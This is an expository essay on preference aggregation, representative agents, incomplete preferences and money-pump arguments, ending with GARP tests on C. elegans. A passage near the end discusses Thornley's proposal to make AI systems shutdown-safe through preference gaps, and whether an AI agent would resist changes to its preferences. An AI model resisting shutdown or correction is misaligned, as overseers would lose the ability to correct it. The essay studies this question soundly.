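A representative agent is an imagined decision-maker whose utility function would reproduce the behaviour of a group. A and B have one as long as their shares of wealth stay fixed. If A always holds half, the pair spends half its wealth on x, like one trader who maximizes XY. If A always holds three quarters, the pair behaves like a trader who maximizes X^(5/8)·Y^(3/8).

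In 1961 the mathematician Edmund Eisenberg proved that any group with fixed shares of income and homothetic preferences has a representative consumer. (Someone with homothetic preferences who becomes twice as rich buys twice as much of everything, if prices stay the same.) *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) gives a simple way to find the representative. Each person has a minimum cost of reaching one unit of utility at given prices. The average of the logarithms of these costs, weighted by income, describes the representative's preferences. Since the weights are incomes, a new distribution of income usually requires a new representative.

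Many economists want a representative who stays the same however the group divides its income. The economist W. M. Gorman worked out in 1953 when this is possible, and Giovanni Antonelli had found a version of the answer in 1886. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, explain it by imagining that one person hands another a dollar. If the distribution of income doesn't matter, the group's total purchases can't change. So everyone must divide an extra dollar among the goods in the same way, whether they are rich or poor. In symbols, person i with income mᵢ must buy

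xᵢ = fᵢ(p) + g(p)·mᵢ,

where p is now the list of all prices. The first term can differ from person to person, but g must be the same for everyone. A and B fail this test, because moving a dollar from A to B takes 75 cents away from spending on x and puts back only 25. Chiappori and Ekeland add that real households fail it too, according to strong evidence from surveys of their spending.

A market does have a utility function over its total holdings when its members all have quasi-linear utility, but only because they never care more about a dollar when they are poor. A quasi-linear utility function has the form v(x) + m, where m is money left over for other things, so an extra dollar always adds the same amount of utility. Suppose A's utility is 8√x + m, B's is 4√x + m, and there are 5 units of x. At a price of 2, A wants 4 units and B wants 1. The price is 2 however they divide the money,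 provided that both can afford what they want. A single trader with utility √80·√X + M, where X and M are the totals, would value x at the same price.

Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, consider a different kind of representative, whose preferences are a weighted average of everyone's utilities. This also requires a strong restriction on individuals, that their utilities be linear in what they receive. This result and Gorman's each rule out one kind of representative, but neither rules out other utility functions for a market. The example of A and B covers only one market, but it directly rules out every smooth utility function of that market's total holdings.

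*Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) shows that a representative consumer exists quite generally if the distribution of income can adjust instead of being fixed in advance. If a planner taxed A and B after every trade to keep their wealth equal, the pair would behave as if it maximized XY, whatever had happened before. Robert, the hospital administrator, can do something similar by moving money from transplants to dialysis. In an ordinary market nobody has the power to redistribute wealth this way, and neither trader will give it up voluntarily.

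A utility function can also be built into a market from the start. An automated market maker is a program that holds a pool of assets and trades with anyone according to a fixed formula. In a common design, the pool holds X units of one asset and Y of another and, ignoring fees, accepts any trade that does not reduce XY. Whenever it holds 10 of each, its price is 1, because it has no members whose wealth could have changed. However, according to *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies* (2026), the combined trade-offs of the people who trade with such a pool need not fit a single utility function. The condition for one agent to represent them is that they share the same homothetic preferences.

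### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Even when a representative agent exists, its preferences may not be the group's. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) describes an example by Michael Jerison in which two people have fixed shares of income and a representative agent reproduces their combined purchases exactly. The representative prefers situation a to situation b, but both people prefer b.

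In an example from Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, consumers with a total income of 3 spend 1 on the first good and 2 on the second, whatever the prices. A new tariff changes the prices from 1 and 64 to 32 and 32. If all the consumers have the same tastes, the change is as bad for them as losing half their income, or 1.5. But total purchases would be the same if one person with an income of 1 bought only the first good and another with an income of 2 bought only the second. In that case, the first person's income now buys 1/32 of what it did, which is equivalent to losing 31/32, and the second person's buys twice as much, which is equivalent to gaining 2. Together they gain 33/32. (The paper gives the total as 63/32, apparently by mistake.) So an observer can't tell whether the tariff helped consumers overall, even with complete knowledge of the market's total demand.

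*Beyond the Mean* (2024) points out that average demand alone can't distinguish a representative consumer who only fits the group's behaviour from one whose welfare also tracks the group's. Data on how much demand varies between consumers can help test for the difference. This makes it harder to infer the goal claim from the utility claim by observing a market from outside, because the function that predicts what a market will buy may rank outcomes in an order that none of its members would accept.

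### What total demand can look like

In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu asked what an observer can conclude about a market's total demand from the fact that every trader in it maximizes utility. Their answer concerns excess demand, which is the amount of each good a trader wants minus the amount the trader already has. Kirman lists three properties that a market's excess demand inherits from its members:

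1. It changes continuously as prices change.
2. Its total value at the going prices is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
3. It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that combined excess demand need not have any properties beyond these three. For any rule that has them, there is a group of ordinary utility maximizers, no more numerous than the goods, whose combined excess demand follows the rule at all prices that aren't too close to zero. Mantel showed that this remains true even if every trader has homothetic preferences. Total demand therefore need not satisfy WARP, which forbids choosing A over B in one situation and B over A in another.

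*Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (Toda and Walsh, 2024) describes a simple market with two traders, two goods and three equilibria. For example, suppose each trader starts with one unit of x and one of y. The first has utility 0.1u(x) + 0.9u(y), and the second has 0.9u(x) + 0.1u(y), where u(z) = z − z²/3. Supply equals demand when a unit of x trades for 1 unit of y, and also when it trades for about 0.31 or 3.25 units.

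This happens because the first trader wants more x as its price rises. They mostly want y and sell x to get it. At a price of 1, they keep 0.6 units of x. At a price of 3.25, they are much richer and have nearly as much y as they could want (u stops rising at 1.5 units of y), so they keep about 0.85 of x.

Both traders start with the same goods, so they are equally rich at every price. An observer who knew the distribution of wealth could predict the price in A and B's market, but here the observer would also need to know how the market arrived at its present price. Toda and Walsh call this u "arguably pathological", but they report similar examples with more conventional preferences.

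The theorems show that strange markets are possible, not that they are common. Toda and Walsh point out that the theorems don't cover markets with restrictions such as limits on how utilities can curve or on how tastes and possessions are related. Chiappori and Ekeland call it "somewhat excessive" to conclude, as some economists did, that the theory of competitive markets can't be tested at all. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin later derived conditions that can be tested by an observer who knows the hidden state, in this case each person's income, as well as the market's prices and totals.

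### When one buyer's demand depends on another's

All these results assume that what a trader wants depends only on prices and on the trader's own wealth and tastes. Otherwise, a market may have no equilibrium. Suppose competing makers sell a designer bag at its cost of 3. A snob would pay 10 for one, but only if a certain imitator doesn't have one. The imitator would pay 5, but only if the snob has one. If the snob buys a bag, the imitator buys one too. The snob then gets rid of theirs, the imitator does the same, and the snob wants one again. Competition keeps the price at 3, and at that price no division of bags between the two will last.

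The example depends on nobody being able to buy half a bag. When people can adjust their purchases smoothly, economists can often prove that an equilibrium exists even though people care about what others buy, but there may be several equilibria. Suppose two friends can each use one of two messaging services, and a service is worth 10 to each friend if both use it and nothing otherwise. They could both pay for the first service while nobody would buy the second at any price, or the other way round. The price of a service then depends on which one the friends happened to choose, so an observer can't infer from it how good the service is.

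### Wentworth's committee

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth uses markets to argue that a system can lack a utility function and still be impossible to exploit. He says a market lacks one because its preferences depend on its history. Different histories leave its members with different shares of the wealth, and the market may then hold different portfolios even at the same prices.

In A and B's market, history can also change the price while the total holdings stay the same. Suppose they start with equal wealth, and a visitor makes a single offer of 5 units of x in exchange for 1 of y. Either trader would gladly accept. If A takes the offer, and A and B then trade with each other until they reach equilibrium, the price of x settles at 0.60. If B takes it, the price settles at about 0.47. The market ends with 15 units of x and 9 of y in both cases, but A has half the wealth in the first case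 and only three eighths in the second.

Yet no series of offers from a visitor can leave the two traders with less x in total and no more y. Neither trader accepts a deal that leaves them worse off, so both end at least as well off as they began. If they did end with less x and no more y, they could have given themselves the same final holdings out of their original goods and shared the leftover x, making both better off than at the start. That is impossible because the starting allocation was efficient.

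Wentworth generalizes from markets to committees in which every member has a veto. In his example, one member likes pepperoni on a pizza and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other likes mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. We can score each pizza for each member.

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

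The committee accepts a swap only if neither score falls. It will trade a plain pizza for any of the others, but it won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. If it were indifferent between those two, it would accept free swaps in both directions. An observer could give the four pizzas utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, with 1 for pepperoni and 2 for mushroom, and the committee would never accept a swap that lowered this number. Reversing the 1 and the 2 would work just as well, but neither version predicts that the committee will refuse to trade the pizza rated 1 for the pizza rated 2.

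Wentworth claims that a committee of this kind can represent any system that has finitely many options and no cycles in its preferences. The committee needs one member for each score required to reproduce the system's pattern of acceptances and refusals. The pizza example needs two members, and a system with infinitely many options may need infinitely many.

To include history-dependent systems, he splits states that look the same from outside. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. If "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" count as two different states, the contradiction disappears. The traveller can't go directly from one of these states to the other, so never has to choose between them. Similarly, A and B will never both agree to move from one row of their table to another, because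 one of them would lose.

An observer who can split states freely can explain away any inconsistency, as with Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem. But splitting is reasonable for a market because the observer can check the traders' accounts, and so would have reason to believe in the hidden state even if the prices showed no inconsistency.

The veto rule also leaves some choices open. If the committee has only a plain pizza and someone offers it a choice of pepperoni or mushroom, neither member would veto either one. When a reader raised this problem, Wentworth replied that the outcome depends on the system's internal structure, which the preferences don't describe. For example, A's and B's utility functions don't determine which of them gets to accept the visitor's offer.

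A committee that refuses so many swaps may be passing up gains, and its members might do better by making contracts with each other. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* points out that to conclude that a system nobody can drain has a utility function, one must also assume that the system doesn't pass up certain gains.

In a market, the committee is real, because A and B exist and each can refuse a trade. For other systems, Wentworth's argument implies only that some imaginary committee would make the same choices, much as Afriat's theorem implies that some utility function fits a shopper's purchases. Neither result shows how the choices are actually made. Wentworth suspects that the committee is often real, and he would bet that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several optimizers negotiating with one another. He also conjectures that evolution rarely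 produces committee-like behaviour without real subagents. A system made of subagents still avoids wasting resources by going in circles when one subagent's aims change, while most changes to other designs would destroy that property. He has not proved this conjecture, and his representation covers only choices without uncertainty. To establish that a bacterium or a brain works like a market, researchers would have to find the committee's members and show that each can block a decision.

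## Whether avoiding waste requires complete preferences

Suppose a dealer sells chairs for 3 coins or more, buys identical chairs for 1 coin or less, and never trades at a price in between. Nobody can run a money pump on this dealer. If a series of trades leaves the dealer with as many chairs as before, the dealer must have sold as many as they bought and made at least 2 coins per chair sold.

On Monday a customer offers a dealer 2.5 coins for a chair, and on Tuesday another offers to sell the dealer an identical chair for 1.5. The dealer refuses both. Accepting both would have left the dealer with the same number of chairs and one more coin, so refusing both was a dominated plan, even though nobody took anything from the dealer.

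Valuing chairs at any single price would have prevented this. A dealer who valued a chair at 2 coins would have accepted both offers, while one who valued it at 2.8 would have refused the first and accepted the second, getting an extra chair for 1.3 coins less than it was worth to them.

The two refusals alone don't prove that the dealer has no utility function. The shop may have room for only five chairs, so the fifth is worth 3 coins to the dealer and a sixth would be worth only 1. An observer can check this by waiting until the dealer sells a chair. If the dealer will then pay up to 3 coins to replace it, lack of space explains the refusals, and the dealer's only mistake was to consider each offer separately. If the dealer still won't pay more than 1, the fifth chair would have to be worth both at least 3 coins and at most 1. No utility function can assign it both values, at least if a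 coin is worth about the same to the dealer throughout.

A system can be impossible to exploit and still pass up sure gains. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued with Wentworth about this difference and later wrote up the argument as a dialogue. Soares conceded that he had sometimes used "you can't pump money out" loosely, to mean both that a system can't be exploited and that it doesn't pass up sure gains. They disagreed about how common the second property is. Wentworth thought that competition weeds out exploitable systems, but saw no comparably strong reason for systems to stop refusing gains. Soares thought the gains themselves were reason enough, at least for anyone competent enough to notice them.

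### Gaps and ties

The dealer has incomplete preferences, which means that there are pairs of options the dealer neither ranks nor counts as exactly equal. A chair and 2 coins are one such pair, even though the dealer always ends up with one or the other. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes this lack of preference from indifference by asking whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide after somebody adds a dollar to the egg.

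A single utility function can't represent a gap. If the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg with a dollar would have more than the album, and the agent would always choose it. A set of utility functions can represent the gap. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006) removes completeness from a standard list of axioms for choice under uncertainty, and finds that a convex set of expected utilities replaces the usual single one. The agent prefers one option to another only when every expected utility in the set ranks it higher. The dealer's set contains a utility function for every price from 1 to 3. Selling a chair for 2.5 coins is a gain at some of those prices and a loss at others, so the dealer doesn't prefer to sell.

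Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, which leaves room for options that people can't compare. They show how to use only aggregate data, such as vote totals, to sometimes reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. This requires an instrumental variable, roughly something that can affect choices without affecting how much people value the options. For example, the order of names on a ballot shouldn't matter to voters who rank all the candidates. They apply their methods to Ohio's 2018 midterm elections.

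Gaps in the dealer's preferences also affect what an observer can infer from efficiency, because the dealer has no marginal rate of substitution between chairs and coins. Michael Mandler's *Economics without Preferences* (2025) develops an economics for people who, like the dealer, pursue their interests without making the fine-grained trade-offs that economists usually assume.

Suppose a second dealer sells chairs for 5 coins or more and buys them for 2 or less. The two dealers will never trade with each other, because neither will pay what the other asks. Their allocation is therefore already efficient, yet they don't value chairs at the same rate, because neither has a single rate. Efficiency requires only that their ranges overlap, as they do between 2 and 3 coins. If the market price of a chair rose from 1.2 coins to 2.8, the first dealer wouldn't trade at either price, so someone watching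 the dealer could miss the change.

### What the cited theorems prove

Thornley mainly argues against an argument much like the one Shah answered, that advanced AI systems won't waste anything and so will maximize expected utility. Its main premise is that coherence theorems exist. Thornley defines these as theorems stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. He denies that any exist, and he found that none of the theorems people usually cite meets the definition.

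| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short of Thornley's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent maximizes expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness | It does not mention dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | The same kind of result, with the agent's probabilities also derived from its preferences | It does not mention dominated strategies |
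| Dutch book argument | Someone can lead an agent into bets that guarantee a loss exactly when its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | It restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of positive probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

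The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites, comes closest to showing that avoiding waste requires complete preferences. But it assumes the agent already has a utility for every outcome, so it can't show that the chair dealer ought to have such utilities.

Money-pump arguments might fill this gap. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives one for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Thornley points out that such arguments are not theorems, because they need assumptions about how the agent makes decisions. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all use completeness as a premise, so they lose their support if the argument for completeness fails.

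Several readers replied that Thornley was attacking a definition few people relied on. One defined coherence theorems loosely as proofs that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property, a definition the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem clearly meets. Another comment compared the essay's title to saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley answered that people can use the name however they like, but the argument's premise is still false.

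The quotations Thornley collected suggest that he didn't invent the definition. Steve Omohundro, an early writer on AI risk, claimed that a system can always represent its preferences with expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing. Yudkowsky wrote that if behaviour doesn't fit this pattern, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot." Both passages make the claim that Thornley denies, although the readers' complaint about the title was fair.

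One commenter also objected that agents are dominated when they pass up free money, not only when someone pumps money out of them. By that standard the chair dealer is dominated, so it isn't enough for Thornley to show that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid being pumped.

### Planning around a gap

Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. It had no preference against either swap, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley notes that the agent didn't have to make both swaps. It could have followed a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it had already turned down. Under that policy, it would keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar.

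This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose it turned down X and now faces a choice between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. The policy requires Z, which goes against the agent's preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken X.

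The policy doesn't cover the case where an agent starts with just the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. Philosophers call this a single-sweetening money pump. Wentworth's committee would veto the first swap and never get the dollar.

Thornley's solution is the Caprice Rule. The agent compares whole sequences of trades and rules out any whose result is worse than another's on at least one of the agent's utility functions and better on none. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. It may end up with the album or with the egg and a dollar, but not with the egg alone, which is worse than the egg and a dollar on every function.

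The same rule stops the chair dealer from wasting a coin.

| Plan | Change in holdings | Gain if a chair is worth 1 | Gain if a chair is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | None | 0 | 0 |
| Only sell at 2.5 | One chair fewer, 2.5 coins more | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Only buy at 1.5 | One chair more, 1.5 coins fewer | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both offers | One coin more | 1 | 1 |

Refusing both offers is the only plan ruled out, because accepting both is better at every price from 1 to 3. The dealer may still turn down Monday's customer, but must then buy from Tuesday's.

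Gustafsson would object that Monday's offer is gone by Tuesday, so it shouldn't affect what the dealer does next. He argues that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. Thornley replies that the argument about AI needs a different assumption, that advanced systems will in fact ignore options they no longer have. He sees no reason to expect this, since remembering those options protects a system at no cost to its preferences. (One commenter pointed out that memory isn't free either.)

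The assumption that the agent foresees its offers is harder to defend. Suppose an agent prefers a bicycle to a scooter and a scooter to skates, but has a gap between the bicycle and the skates. It picks the skates over the bicycle, pays a penny to swap them for the scooter, and pays another penny to swap the scooter for the bicycle, which it could have had for nothing. Thornley answers that an agent that foresaw these offers would take the bicycle at the start. A reader noticed that this agent would even pay a penny for the bicycle to avoid the extra offers that come with the skates. Thornley was inclined to call this behaviour irrational, though not dominated. He also said that he had become less confident that advanced AI systems would know their offers in advance, and that the money pump seems to work without that assumption.

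### Petersen's theorem

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. He proves that an invulnerable agent's preferences don't have to be complete or even transitive, but they must be strongly acyclic. This means that if each option in a cycle is at least as good as the next, none is strictly better than the next. Preferences are strongly acyclic if and only if some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all of them.

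The agent must also follow a rule that Petersen calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. It considers every plan still open to it and discards any that is worse than another, along with any that it regards as exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then pick any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage. Because the agent chooses only among plans it hasn't discarded, it never acts against its preferences.

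Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is invulnerable in finite decision trees, which map out the choices and chance events the agent may face. If the agent makes a fresh plan at every step, the result holds when the agent knows what will happen, and also under uncertainty as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. That condition can fail if someone predicts the agent's choices and acts on the prediction. If the agent instead works backwards from the end of the tree, it is invulnerable even without the condition.

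Some people worry that an agent with incomplete preferences will gradually fill the gaps until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, even though it doesn't prefer hay to water. Wentworth objects that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan and then acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that the agent might choose differently if it were given the same options again.

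The chair dealer shows why an observer would find this hard to settle. Each plan that the Caprice Rule allows is the best plan at some single price. If a chair is worth less than 1.5 coins, the best plan is just to sell. Between 1.5 and 2.5 coins it is to accept both offers, and above 2.5 it is just to buy. An observer who saw one week of trading would therefore always find a price that fits.

Watching the dealer for a second week might not reveal the gap in the dealer's preferences. Suppose the same offers return, and the dealer only sells in the first week and only buys in the second. The dealer ends one coin richer, but accepting all four offers would have brought in two. A dealer who plans for both weeks together and avoids waste can't trade this way, for the same reason that Robert, the hospital administrator, had to have a cut-off price per life. Avoiding waste over the whole period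 gives the dealer a consistent price, even though the dealer started without one. To detect the gap, an observer might need a second dealer with identical preferences, who could settle on a different price.

Petersen also proves a limit on how far gaps can close when the agent meets options it had never considered. Suppose an agent can rank any two teas and any two coffees, but never a tea against a coffee. However many choices it makes, it will remain free to pick either the best tea or the best coffee. The proof assumes no chance events and transitive comparability, which means that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. The chair dealer fails the second condition, because the dealer can compare a chair with 5 coins, and 5 coins with 2, but not a chair with 2 coins. The limit therefore applies to gaps that no amount of money could close, but not to price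 ranges like the dealer's.

### Contracts that fill the gaps

Soares's dialogue describes a market with two traders, Alice and Bob. One offer would take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms. Another would give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second, although by accepting both they would gain 2 peppers without losing any mushrooms. Soares argues that competent traders would accept both offers and that Alice would then give Bob one of the peppers.

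Even if Alice and Bob couldn't pay each other, they could agree in advance on which deals to accept. Suppose a stranger will toss a fair coin and offer either a deal that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or the same deal with their roles reversed. If Alice and Bob agree beforehand to accept whichever deal comes up, each will gain about $500,000 on average.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell retract Wentworth's earlier claim that a system can have incomplete preferences without following a dominated strategy. They imagine two people, David and John, who share a pizza and can each veto any swap.

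| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they can only get from mushroom to pepperoni by first swapping to anchovy, they'll never get there, because John would veto the first swap and David would veto the second. They could sign a contract in which each gives up that veto.

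A simple contract may be unfair to one of them. Suppose that on a quarter of evenings they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy. On the other evenings they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David loses anchovy more often than he gains it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. Here, David should give up his veto with probability one third.

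| Arrangement | What they eat | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | ¼ mushroom, ¾ anchovy | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give them up | ¼ anchovy, ¾ pepperoni | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| David gives his up with probability ⅓ | ¾ anchovy, ¼ pepperoni | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The randomized contract leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni, so both of them gain.

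Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. If there is no such trio, a utility function that gives unranked options the same utility describes the system. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because a system that has them can do better by filling them in. They also argue that if markets have no representative agent, as some economists say, someone could get paid for arranging the missing contracts, and they ask why those economists aren't rich yet.

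The two traders whose prices depended on their hidden wealth could make such a contract by agreeing in advance to keep their shares of the wealth fixed.

Wentworth and Lorell don't claim a rigorous proof. They assume that David and John expect the same offers and that bargaining doesn't break down. One reader pointed out that contracts may be expensive, and that even when they are free, people with private information can't always reach an efficient bargain. Another imagined two people who each want to stay alive. Neither will trade their own life for the other's, and no later trade can compensate whoever dies.

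The argument also applies only to systems whose parts can make agreements. In the dialogue, Wentworth remarks that it won't lead the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy on the side. Soares accepts that many existing systems are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. So if bacteria or real markets avoid being exploited, that is only weak evidence that they have a utility function.

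### How much an agent can foresee

Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. If David and John know that pepperoni will follow anchovy, the Caprice Rule already tells them to give up the mushroom pizza, so they don't need a contract. If they don't know, they'll never find out that they missed the pepperoni, so they have no reason to change their preferences.

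The remaining case is a far-sighted designer, or a process like evolution, that shapes a short-sighted system in advance. Wentworth and Lorell had this case in mind, and Thornley accepts that a designer might benefit from filling the gaps in the system's preferences. But he says the benefit depends on which offers are likely. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses between A and B. Choosing A means missing an improved A half the time, and choosing B means missing an improved B half the time. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is always one half, so giving it a fixed preference wouldn't help.

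Wentworth thought this missed the main difficulty, which is that an agent can plan far ahead and still not know which trades it will be able to make. He suspected that the Caprice Rule works mainly because the examples use small decision trees, which implicitly give most trades no chance of happening. In a larger world, where almost any trade might come up, he expected gaps in an agent's preferences to cause greater losses. Petersen answered that his proofs don't depend on the size or complexity of the tree. An agent that is wrong about its future may choose badly, but an agent with complete preferences would make mistakes in the same situations.

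Thornley extended the rule to uncertain offers by having the agent compare gambles. Suppose someone can't rank a career in accounting against one in music. If they choose music, there is a small chance they can later switch to accounting with an extra dollar of salary. Thornley thinks they may reasonably have no preference between accounting now and music with that chance. If so, choosing accounting isn't a dominated plan.

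A commenter disagreed, arguing that someone who chose music and switched whenever they could would never get an outcome they liked less than accounting, and would sometimes get one they liked more. Thornley replied that anyone who always followed this reasoning would have circular preferences.

1. Music would be better than a coin toss between music with a dollar less and accounting with a dollar more.
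2. That coin toss would be better than accounting.
3. Accounting would be better than a coin toss between accounting with a dollar less and music with a dollar more.
4. That coin toss would be better than music.

Each step follows the commenter's reasoning, because the agent strictly prefers the better option on one side of the coin and doesn't rank the two options on the other. But the four steps lead from music back to music. So under uncertainty, an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid waste if waste only means choosing a gamble it likes less than another available one. If waste also includes passing up a possible improvement without getting anything the agent ranks higher in return, avoiding it can require circular preferences.

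Thornley has a practical reason to defend gaps. He hopes designers could make AI systems safe to shut down by giving them no preference about when a shutdown happens. But he concedes that such a system might not preserve its gaps. An agent that prefers tea to coffee has a reason to resist having that preference reversed, since it would then choose coffee. An agent with a gap between the egg and the album has no such reason to resist being given a preference for the egg, since by its present standards choosing the egg is no worse than choosing the album.

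## Tests on animals and cells

If every behaviour fits some utility function, then both a rock and *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, have one. Wentworth has asked in what sense *E. coli* comes close to maximizing expected utility while a rock does not. He wants a falsifiable answer, so the answer has to specify what the bacterium values and predict some of its behaviour.

Money pumps don't help much in testing animals and cells. Wentworth points out that a bacterium can't sign contracts or consider arbitrary trades, and that any energy it wastes is usually lost as heat, so nobody profits. Researchers have instead mostly tested animals by offering them choices and checking whether those choices are consistent, as economists do with shoppers. For cells, they have mostly calculated the best thing the cell could do and compared it with what the cell does.

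### A worm with a budget

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, applied GARP to a worm with 302 neurons. The goods were two species of bacteria that the worms eat. Worms grow faster on one species than on the other.

The experimenters clamped each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid, each carrying one of the two foods, so its head swung between them. A worm swallows by contracting its throat, and electrodes recorded each contraction, or pump. Pumps served as money, because a pump spent in one stream was not available for the other. The price of a food was the number of pumps needed to swallow a given number of bacteria, so doubling a food's density halved its price. Making both foods denser had the same effect as giving the worm a larger budget. Some worms pumped much more than others, so the researchers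 compared the share of its pumps that each worm spent on each food.

They tested 203 worms on seven pairs of densities, which gave seven budgets. Each worm faced a single budget for 12 minutes, to keep it from filling up and changing its preferences. About half the worms had spent the previous day with both foods, and the rest had not. The researchers averaged each group's choices on each budget and checked the seven averages against GARP. Neither group violated it. They also redrew the averages 100 million times to allow for sampling error, and still found no violations.

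But the test was easy to pass. A simulated worm that chose at random passed 87 percent of the time, mainly because there were few budgets and two of them were close together. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to the real worms' choices and used it to predict their choices on a set of 11 budgets that a random chooser passes only 6 percent of the time. The predicted choices passed at least 98 percent of the time. This is better evidence, although no worm has faced those 11 budgets.

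The curve rises steadily, meaning that the worms spent a larger share of their pumps on the better food when it was more plentiful relative to the plainer food. Katzen and colleagues prove that choices that follow such a curve satisfy GARP. Suppose that on budget A a worm could swallow 10 units of the better food or 20 of the plainer food, and that on budget B these numbers are reversed. The two budget lines cross at 6⅔ units of each. To violate GARP, the worm would have to spend more than two thirds of its pumps on the better food on budget A, where that food is scarcer, and less than one third on budget B, where it is more plentiful. A worm can't do this if it spends a larger share on the better food when that food is more plentiful.

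A worm that ignored density and always made exactly half its pumps in each stream would also pass the test on any set of budgets, because it would behave as if it maximized the amount of one food multiplied by the amount of the other. The average of many worms choosing at random would pass too, if there were enough worms to bring it close to one half. The researchers' benchmark doesn't account for this, because it draws one random share per budget, whereas each of their data points averages between 6 and 28 worms.

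The real worms were not choosing at random, since the average share of pumps they used on each food changed strongly with the relative price. When the better food was dilute enough, they used most of their pumps on the plainer one. This is good evidence that worms trade food quality against the amount they get per pump. The GARP result adds less evidence, and it describes the average worm rather than any particular worm, because a worm that makes only one choice can't violate GARP.

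Katzen and colleagues also found a utility function that fits the averages well:

U(h, m) = (βh^ρ + (1 − β)m^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where h and m are the amounts of the better and plainer foods. Economists often use this function for human shoppers. The number β measures how much weight the better food gets. The number ρ measures how easily one food replaces the other. If ρ is 1, they trade at a constant rate, and the worm should spend everything on whichever is the better buy. If ρ is lower, each food becomes less valuable as the worm gets more of it. Experience with both foods raised β and ρ.

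### How the worm does it

The worms pumped at nearly the same rate in both streams, so their choices depended on how long they kept their heads in each. Katzen and colleagues propose that some sensory neurons cut short the current bend of the head when a food smell fades, while others extend the bend when a smell gets stronger. If the combined effect grows steadily with the difference between the streams, the head will spend more time on the better side, and the worm's choices will satisfy GARP without any neuron computing utility.

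The researchers found no signal of utility in AWC, one of the worm's 12 pairs of food-sensing neurons. AWC responded when the worm moved from the better food to the plainer one, and it responded most when the two were equally dense, so density could not help the worm tell which was better. Its activity did not track the utility of what the worm ate, the worm's preference for the better food, or any other measure of value they tried. They recorded only from AWC, so the worm might still represent utility elsewhere.

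They also asked what the worm might be maximizing, and had more success in ruling out candidates than in finding one. The worms ate some of both foods, which doesn't fit any of three simple goals. A worm maximizing its intake of the better food would never eat the plainer one. A worm maximizing its total intake would feed only in the denser stream. A worm maximizing its growth would do almost the same, because worms grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on the better food and 0.43 on the plainer one. That advantage of about 16 percent per bacterium is too small to make up for any of the differences in density they tested.

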